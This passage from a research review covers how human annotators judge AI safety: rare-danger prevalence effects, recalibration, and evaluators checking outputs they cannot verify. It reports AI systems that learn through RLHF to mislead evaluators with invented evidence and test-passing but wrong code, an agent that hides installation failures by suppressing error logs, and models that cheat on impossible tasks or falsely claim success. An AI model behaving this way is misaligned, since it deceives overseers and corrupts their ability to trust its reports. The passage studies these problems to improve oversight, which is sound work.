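The students' data followed the formula. Epping and colleagues drew one, three, five or seven judgments of each image at random and took the majority. As the number of judgments increased, the miss rate rose at 10% prevalence but fell at 25% prevalence, where individuals caught most of the blasts.

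An average can hide this problem. Suppose 80% of annotators catch each obvious unsafe reply, 30% catch each subtle one, and the two kinds are equally common. A single annotator then catches 55% of all unsafe replies, and so does a majority vote of seven. But the majority vote catches more of the obvious replies and fewer than half as many of the subtle ones as a single annotator does.

A developer mainly worried about misses could send a reply for further review if any of three annotators flags it. If each annotator caught unsafe replies at the students' rate, and their errors were independent, this rule would catch 87% of the unsafe replies. If each also flagged 5% of the safe replies, the rule would send 14% of the safe replies for review.

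### Changing the feedback and the question

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. They randomly divided the app's users into four groups, and 290 people took part. Two-thirds of the images were the ones to be labeled, and 20% of those were blasts in every group. The other third were feedback images, either 20% or 50% of them blasts, for which the app revealed the answer and awarded points. People either answered yes or no or used a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast, and a scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities.

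The researchers compared individual answers with the combined answers of nine people, using a 50% cutoff. The rates below are for the images without feedback.

| Blasts among feedback images | Form of answer | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Misses, nine people combined | False alarms, nine people combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes or no | About 35–40% | About 10–15% | 28% | Under 3% |
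| 20% | Probability | About 35–40% | About 10–15% | Much lower than 28% | Under 3% |
| 50% | Yes or no | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% |
| 50% | Probability | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% | Lower than with 20% | Higher than with 20% |

Balanced feedback left people with similar rates of misses and false alarms, even though the images they had to label were no different and blasts made up only 30% of everything they saw. The feedback probably changed their criterion rather than their skill, since misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from older experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only short bursts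 of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Individuals who stated probabilities missed about as many blasts as those who answered yes or no. Stating probabilities helped only when the researchers combined the answers. Suppose five people think a cell is 40% likely to be a blast and four think it is 80% likely. A majority vote would miss the blast, five to four, but the average probability is 58%, which would catch it. The results differ because a yes-or-no question records 40% and 2% as the same answer.

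### Recalibrating people and recalibrating crowds

People who state probabilities may be consistently too high or too low. Epping and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where *p* is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 spreads them further apart. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the feedback images, for which they knew the answers, and applied them to the rest.

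When they did this separately for each person in the group whose feedback images were 20% blasts, individual misses rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues say that individual corrections can be unstable when people have seen few feedback images, and can overcorrect when targets are rare. A person who labeled the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 with feedback, only about 13 of them blasts.

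Even a perfect correction could have increased the misses. Suppose novices give a group of cells a 60% chance of being blasts, but only 35% of those cells are. The correction would lower the estimates to 35%, which is below the cutoff, so every blast in the group would be missed. An unskilled person judging rare targets will seldom have good grounds for a probability above 50%.

Averaging these corrected probabilities did not solve the problem, because misses stayed around 55% however many people the researchers included. The averages were far too low. When they fell between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters of the cells were blasts. This can happen when people have partly independent evidence. If blasts make up 20% of the images and three people each arrive at 40% from independent evidence, the probability given all their evidence is 83%, but the average is still 40%.

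The researchers therefore applied the formula a second time, to the combined figures. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms still only about 3%. For example, with made-up values of 3 for α and 2.8 for β, the formula changes a combined figure of 10% to 2%, 28% to 50%, and 36% to 75%. With those values, counting a cell as a blast when the corrected figure exceeds 50% is the same as counting it when the combined figure exceeds 28%.

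When α is positive, the formula preserves the order of the cells. So the crowd had already ranked most blasts above most other cells, and the cutoff was in the wrong place. A developer with ordinary yes-or-no labels might get some of the same benefit by counting three "yes" votes out of nine as a positive, though Epping and colleagues did not test that. They also recalibrated the crowd only after recalibrating its members, so it is unclear whether recalibrating the members helped.

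The labels' errors largely carried over to AI models. The researchers trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blasts, and classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Classifiers trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blasts in that condition. But in every condition, the classifiers' probabilities were less reliable than those in their training labels.

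Both balanced feedback and recalibration need items already known to be positive. Developers have these for blatant requests, but they have to invent them for the most extreme behavior. If invented examples are easier to spot than real ones, a correction based on them will put the cutoff in the wrong place. A prevalence of 20% is also high for safety monitoring, where positives can be so rare that most flags are wrong even when error rates are low.

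### From blood cells to AI outputs

Almost no experiments have varied the share of dangerous items while people reviewed AI outputs, moderated content or read agents' logs. The claim that the prevalence effect applies to these tasks is therefore an inference, mainly from experiments on similar ones.

The best support from a text task comes from *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which people each handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The task is much like reviewing AI output, in that most items are routine and the dangerous ones look like them.

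A study of security alarms is less supportive. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, had people decide which alarms from a simulated monitoring system were real. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms worked more slowly but did not catch a significantly smaller share of the real attacks. The task resembles reviewing suspicious agent logs, but even in the harder condition 14% of the alarms were real, which is far above one in a thousand.

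People can miss many errors in AI output even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors the researchers had planted. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of the ratings they saw were planted errors, so rarity cannot explain the misses. They caught 55% of the large errors and 29% of the small ones. If the prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, they would catch even fewer errors at lower, more realistic error rates.

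In content moderation, screening out harmless items first can make violations less rare for human reviewers. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which a language model removed 41.5% of the items in a review queue as harmless and passed on 95.1% of the violations. By those figures, violations would be about 1.6 times as prevalent in the remaining queue, for example 1.6% instead of 1%. That gain is modest, and no person would see the other 4.9% of violations. The researchers did not measure whether the higher prevalence made people better at finding violations.

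Given this evidence, it is reasonable to expect the prevalence effect in safety annotators who know that danger is rare or who learn it from item-by-item feedback. It is much less clear what happens without that knowledge or feedback.

### What rarity does to each form

Binary safety labels are the most vulnerable to errors caused by rare positives, because the annotator's criterion determines the answer and the label doesn't record how close the decision was. Showing annotators more unsafe examples during feedback should reduce misses but increase false alarms. The developer should still measure error rates on a separate set with natural prevalence, as Epping and colleagues recommend.

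Moving the cutoff on scalar ratings afterward helps only if the number has a clear meaning. Epping and colleagues could recalibrate because people stated the probability of something that was either true or false. A harm rating of 60 out of 100 mixes probability with severity, and there is no set of known answers to correct it against. Ratings could also drift as severe items become rarer. Levari and colleagues found this kind of drift in people's standard for unethical proposals, but they collected only yes-or-no answers.

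In a preference comparison, the annotator can't see how rare unsafe replies are. They must choose the less safe of two replies every time, so they can't default to "no" even when unsafe replies are very rare. In the standard model, the annotator from the earlier table would pick the unsafe reply in 92% of pairs that contain exactly one. This is the main reason comparisons are attractive in theory for rare danger, but these experiments did not test it.

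The base rate still affects what the annotator sees. If 1% of replies are unsafe and the developer pairs them at random, about 98% of the pairs contain two safe replies. An annotator who mostly sees such pairs may stop looking for danger and choose by tone or length, even when a dangerous reply does appear. The developer also can't recover the base rate from the choices, since a comparison ranks two replies without showing whether either is unsafe.

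There is little evidence either way for written critiques. If annotators write a critique only when they notice a problem, they will write none for the problems they miss. Requiring a critique of every reply would prevent single-click answers, but after hundreds of harmless replies annotators could write "no problems found" just as automatically.

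## Experiments on outputs the evaluator cannot check

Better feedback and a better cutoff do not help an annotator who reads an entire recipe and still cannot tell whether it would work.

Researchers study how people judge outputs they cannot check by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. They show an AI system's answers to people who lack the time, source text or expertise to check them, then count how many of the verdicts are correct. This measures accuracy, which agreement statistics cannot do. The restrictions simulate the difficulty of judging questions that nobody can settle yet, such as whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. The simulation is imperfect because people facing an unfamiliar danger may not know what to check, whereas people who are only short of time usually do.

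### Training a chatbot to win approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on a reward model's scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people judge by appearances, the chatbot may learn to give answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models that are now well out of date.

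One model answered questions about stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the model's answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The other model wrote programs, which were checked for correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem. Ten students with programming experience judged these programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

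RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them and made more mistakes.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
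| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for cases where an evaluator approves a wrong output, which would be a miss in a safety check.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. Neither do a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF.

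Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After RLHF, they more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers about the stories. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard. These figures are not honest probabilities because the pay rewarded overstatement. On the programming task, a verdict given with certainty earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while a 75% verdict earned $4 or $2. Someone with a 60% chance of being right could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for reporting 75%.

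### What made the wrong answers convincing

The story model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One argument from before RLHF began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and contained subtler fallacies. In one case the model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

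After RLHF, the model's programs were better at passing the kind of test that people write. Evaluators typically tried a few simple inputs, and the reward in training had come from two simple tests. Incorrect programs written before RLHF usually failed the evaluator's first test, but some written afterward passed all three to five tests that the evaluator tried. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

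Evaluators took similar shortcuts in other studies. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people judged more assertive text to be more factual. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported being overwhelmed by the work. A chatbot can increase all of these without becoming more accurate.

### The missing story

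Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment produced much of the effect. They inspected the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

The chatbot, too, received too little of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) from an average of about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified about 86% to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the chatbot learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and to defend it.

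Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chatbot that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original result does not show what ordinary RLHF does, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The code had also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

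In a reply included with the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team says that cutting text is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long documents.

The critique weakens the claim about ordinary training more than the finding about people. The evaluators had the full story, so the missing text does not explain why they believed false arguments. The faulty setup may even be a fair model of the worst case. If no annotator can tell whether a toxin recipe works, their approval contains no information about whether it works, and a chatbot trained on that approval can only learn what makes a recipe look harmless. But when feedback contains information about the truth, as in the corrected experiment, training can make the chatbot more accurate.

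Even then, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody tested whether people could spot them. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) examines this issue in AI systems that answer questions about images, and reports that better performance after reinforcement learning does not necessarily make the remaining errors easier for people to verify. The researchers used human judgments to sort 2,728 items into obvious and elusive errors, then trained a model with larger penalties for wrong answers to questions that people check poorly. In a blinded test, people found this model's errors easier to verify.

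*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language can rise together when evaluators use a rating scale. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### When evaluators already know the answer

If people struggle to check an AI system alone, it might help to let them question it. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

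Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), who reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none.

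This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right on 75% of every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. If they answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the others, they score 30% + 70% × 75% = 82.5%, but they have accepted all the model's mistakes on the questions they don't know. If the model improves to 98%, the combined score is 98.6%, so the person adds only 0.6 points and the remaining mistakes still go undetected.

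The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way, since hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers. But the pattern did not appear in questions about stories too long for people to read in full in the time they had, where they would have had little knowledge of their own to use.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. Others who also read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

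The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. Participants knew only that GPT-4 was right most of the time. They stated a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its response.

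After hours of research, participants with the research questions got 73% right and those without them got 74%. They had improved on their initial guesses, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

The research also made participants more confident on average in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that no information had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that it was correct. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Lack of expertise probably contributed too, because someone who doesn't know the law of evidence may read the relevant rule without seeing that it refutes the answer.

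The research questions were not very good either. Experts reviewed those for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% would lead a layperson toward the truth. Recchia and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to these simple forms of help and to judges without expertise. Twelve wrong answers from a 2023 model are also a small sample.

The probabilities contained some useful information. People shifted their probabilities toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, a difference that yes-or-no verdicts would often miss. Averaging many people's probabilities and sending the least certain items to experts might recover some of this information, as recalibration did for crowds judging blood cells, but nobody tested this here.

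### Judging from part of the record

Sometimes an evaluator reasons correctly but still rewards the wrong behavior because the record leaves out the decisive event. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training does in this situation.

Suppose an AI agent has installed one piece of software on a user's computer and must decide whether to install a second. The evaluator sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log normally contains an error message, but the agent can add a command that suppresses such messages. The log then looks the same as if the agent had never attempted the second installation.

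Suppose stopping is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. The evaluator knows about the trick. When the log has nothing about the second piece, they think the agent is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure, so they judge its behavior at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value as judged |
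|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed openly | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid it | Nothing about the second piece | −6 | −3 |
| The agent stopped after the first piece | Nothing about the second piece | 0 | −3 |

Hiding the failure makes the outcome worse by 1 but raises the evaluator's rating of it by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator comparing the hidden failure with the visible one would prefer the hidden one about 88% of the time. An evaluator with the full record would prefer it about 27% of the time. Rating each log separately would also favor the hidden failure, as would a safety label with any cutoff between −5 and −3.

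A more suspicious evaluator discourages the agent from hiding failures, but also from stopping when it should. If *p* is the evaluator's suspicion that an empty log conceals a failure, the log scores −6*p*, so hiding a failure scores worse than showing it once *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. At 90% suspicion, an empty log scores −5.4 whether the agent hid a failure or sensibly stopped. If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, stopping is the best choice, but training will push the agent to try anyway so that its log doesn't look suspicious.

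Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong. For any agent, averaged over everything it does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms measure how far the evaluator judges outcomes too favorably or too harshly. Compare the agent that looks best to the evaluator with one that really is best, and suppose neither is best by the other standard. The first agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, or its underestimation lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by seeming better than it is. The second is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make a good impression.

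The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same record. It does not quantify the loss. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures could be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the problem to AI agents that do safety research. The paper focuses on what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next AI system is safe to release.

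Their argument starts from the fact that training on human feedback rewards whatever reviewers approve. If reviewers reliably catch some kinds of mistake and overlook others, training will mostly remove the kinds they catch. The remaining mistakes will therefore disproportionately be ones they overlook, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 of the 100. If training eliminates the mistakes they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, the reviewers will now catch only about 9 of these 26, so their review is much less informative even though the agent has improved a great deal. A developer who assumes that they still catch 74% will estimate that there are 12 mistakes, less than half the actual number.

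Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that human reviewers have learned to look for, and that many results can share one hidden flaw. Ten papers suggesting that a system is safe could all be wrong because they rely on the same false assumption, even though together they may look like overwhelming evidence. Other sciences often discover such errors when a prediction fails, but with a dangerous AI system that failure could itself be a catastrophe.

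Bowkis and colleagues support this with argument, not an experiment, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to identify because the tasks had no honest solution. To study harder cases, they propose tasks that experts can judge but laypeople cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI system's training cutoff.

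### Allowing for what annotators know

Flawed approval can still be informative if the developer knows how it is flawed. In an early robot experiment recounted in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes just hovered in front of it, and evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded. Standard training treats their approval as a reward for hovering. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could instead treat it as evidence that they value grasping.

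Lang and Forré describe a person's feedback as the sum of the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. A developer who knows these beliefs can calculate the values if the beliefs vary enough. But if evaluators never suspect an agent of tampering with its log, the developer can't learn from their feedback how bad they would consider tampering. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical.

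Lang and colleagues had tried a simpler version on four simulated installation problems. Standard training produced the best behavior in none of them. Training that used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs produced it in three, though one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons could not show that it objected to the suppression.

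*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's choices are likely to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave factual accuracy more weight than standard ones did.

The difficulty is finding out how reliable the annotators are. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B as

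η + β · Δ

where Δ is the true difference in value, β is how well the annotator can detect it, and η is a habit such as favoring a familiar format. Suppose annotators choose A 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.4, and have no such habit. The replies may differ by only 0.4, with annotators who see the difference perfectly (β = 1). Or they may differ by 4, with annotators who barely notice (β = 0.1). The choices look the same in both cases, and the second is the dangerous one. Xing proves that choices alone cannot generally separate the three quantities. Even when β is known, cutting it to a tenth means that annotators must make about 100 times as many choices to show which reply is better, and at zero no number is enough.

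Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time and A to C 55% of the time, but they prefer B to C 73% of the time because that difference is easy to see. If each pair is compared 100 times, B wins 118 comparisons and A wins 110, so a standard reward model will score B highest.

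Information beyond the choices themselves can help. In a simple perception task, Xing found that response times gave some information about the size of the difference between the options. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability from disagreements, assuming that every comparison has a true answer. This should work when mistakes are careless and scattered, but not when most annotators share a false belief. Measuring reliability directly would again require items that have known answers but are as hard to check as the real ones.

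### Forms tested and untested

Most of these experiments asked whether an output was right, and none asked how much harm it could do.

| Study | What the evaluator lacked | What the evaluator gave |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Time | Confidence in five steps, reduced to yes or no |
| Recchia and colleagues | Expertise | A probability, reduced to right or wrong for the main score |
| Lang and colleagues | Part of the record | Comparisons, from a simulated evaluator |

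In these experiments, the yes-or-no verdict on correctness is the closest thing to a binary safety label, and a stated probability is the closest to a scalar rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, human comparisons helped train one of the reward models, but the evaluators did not compare outputs. Recchia and colleagues collected written explanations, but only to understand how people had reasoned. Wen and colleagues say that other forms of feedback might be less vulnerable to misleading outputs and should be tested.

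*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives some indication of what such a test would find. One group scored specific kinds of error and another scored overall quality, and the overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Asking people only which reply is better probably has the same weakness. Asking directly about accuracy should help, although assertive writing biased judgments of accuracy too.

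Ratings may also capture doubts that a verdict misses. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* reported how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings. Their average agreement was clearly lower for planted errors (2.73) than for correct ratings (3.85), even though they objected outright to fewer than half of the errors. But they seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and in 17% when it was right.

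Comparing two replies could plausibly help or hurt evaluators who cannot check them. Seeing a correct reply beside a false one might expose the error, or the false one might win because it is better written. The experiments used stories, programs, law, surgery and an invented language, so we can only infer how people would judge a weapon recipe they cannot check.

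## Written critiques and explanations

The experiments on outputs that people could not check barely tested written critiques. Developers use critiques in two ways. Sometimes a person's critique is itself the judgment that a model learns from. In other cases, a person reads a critique written by someone else, now usually a language model, before giving a verdict. Success in one use is weak evidence for the other, because the first requires people to put a problem into words and the second requires them to tell a sound criticism from a plausible but wrong one.

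### Writing down what the user wants

The most direct test of critiques as judgments concerns users' requests rather than a model's replies. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset in which annotators wrote what each user was probably trying to get and labeled each prompt for harm.

To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, an existing collection of labeled prompts, and kept other prompts from it that the classifiers gave, on average, a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. About 70% of these were adversarial, which usually means that a story, a role or something else disguises the request. The researchers asked six university students to describe the goal behind each prompt in one sentence, leaving out the disguise, and to rate the harm on a four-step scale from completely safe to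 completely harmful. The descriptions were typically 11 words long. After removing unusable items, the researchers had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

One prompt describes a dystopian future and a sharpshooter named Raven, then asks how to hit targets accurately in the video game PUBG. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a game and rated the prompt completely safe. Another prompt asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and the annotator rated it completely harmful. The rating doesn't show how mild that harm is, but the annotator's description of what the user wanted does.

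For training, the researchers reduced the four steps to safe or harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student annotated, kappa was 0.55, lower than in the studies of clearer cases. The new labels matched the original ones on 72% of the prompts. Of all prompts, 15% went from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe. If about half of the prompts were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that the students agreed with one another about 78% of the time, so they disagreed with the original labels only a little more often than with one another.

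### What classifiers gained from the intents

Ferrao and colleagues then trained safety classifiers to produce either the label alone or the intent followed by the label. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If a classifier catches 80% of harmful prompts and 70% of its flags are correct, its F1 is about 0.75.

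| Model | Label only | Intent and label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AIMS | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trained on AIMS with reasoning from a larger model | 0.811 | 0.822 |

The two models took different tests, so only scores for the same model are comparable. Llama's score rose even without training when the prompt asked for an intent, so part of its improvement came from the format. Training then added 0.037 with labels alone and 0.080 with intents. Both trained scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test prompts to choose the best of six training settings for each version.

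Gemma gained much less. When the researchers trained it on the original labels for the same prompts, it scored 0.800, about the same as without training (0.802). Training on the students' labels raised the score to 0.811, and training on their intents raised it to 0.822. The relabeling and the explanations each added 0.011, but both gains are small and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

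The classifier with the highest score was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for a correct label and for stating an intent that matched the student's, as judged by another language model. It averaged 0.836 on five public tests. A classifier that also stated an intent, but was rewarded only for the format and the label, averaged 0.818. The 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.824 to 0.847 and 0.807 to 0.830), and the added reward helped on three tests and hurt on two. Still, 0.836 is a strong result for 1,275 annotated prompts. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 0.815.

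Ferrao and colleagues conclude that asking a model to write the intent, though cheaper, does not reliably recover the user's goal. On a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, two students' intents for the same prompt were more alike (0.62) than a student's and Llama's (0.50). Some of the gap may reflect style, since the students had followed the same guidelines and practiced on the same 30 prompts.

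The training results are a better test but less clear. The researchers tried 12 combinations of a larger model that wrote the reasoning and a smaller one that learned from it. The best classifier used human intents in six combinations, model-written intents in three and no intents in three. By chance, each option would be best in about four, so six is weak evidence for human intents. The evidence that intents of either kind help is even weaker. They were best in nine combinations, but chance alone would give about eight because two of the three options included intents.

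A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct label. In several ordinary chatbot conversations, a basic classifier and a better one described the user's intent in nearly the same harmless terms, but the basic one labeled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. On difficult prompts, most of the basic classifier's mistakes (64% to 69%) were harmful prompts that it labeled harmless. It often gave the user's cover story as the intent.

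AIMS covers only requests, which is the larger limitation for judging dangerous replies. Even a perfect account of the user's purpose does not establish whether the answer is dangerous, as with the pyrotechnics question.

### Critiques that become rewrites

Critiques can also train a chatbot directly, without anyone turning them into a score. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued that each comparison conveys little information and that a critique conveys more. They had a model summarize Reddit posts and wrote a critique of each summary. The model produced 20 rewrites for each critique, and the researchers picked the one closest in meaning to the critique. They then trained the model on the chosen rewrites.

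Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with only 100 critiques to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the critiques shaped the rewrites. The chosen rewrites addressed at least one point in the critique 72% of the time, compared with 15% for rewrites made without seeing the critique. At the time, only the largest models could follow such feedback at all, but this limit matters much less now.

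The larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used up to 5,000 critiques from hired annotators and suggests that critiques and comparisons work best together. A model trained on the critiques wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons selected one. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries 50.8% of the time over new human summaries, which were much better than the earlier human ones. The rate was lower with either kind of feedback alone.

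The first study's method for picking rewrites did no better than chance once many different people wrote the critiques. Asking a language model which rewrite best followed the critique beat a random pick 56% of the time, but choosing the longest rewrite beat a random pick 65% of the time. An accurate critique can still have little influence if a later step selects for something else, such as length.

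Applied to safety, this method could teach a chatbot to leave out the component values that a critic objected to, but it would not produce a classifier that detects such values in another model's reply.

### Finding more flaws with a critic's help

When a critique serves as assistance, the reader makes the judgment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The assisted group submitted about 50% more critiques.

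The additional critiques could be mistaken, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. These writers then checked which critiques had found the flaw and which of the others were valid. The last row of the table is derived from the two rows above it.

| Misleading summaries | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
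| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | About 0.23 | About 0.39 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but people submitted more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

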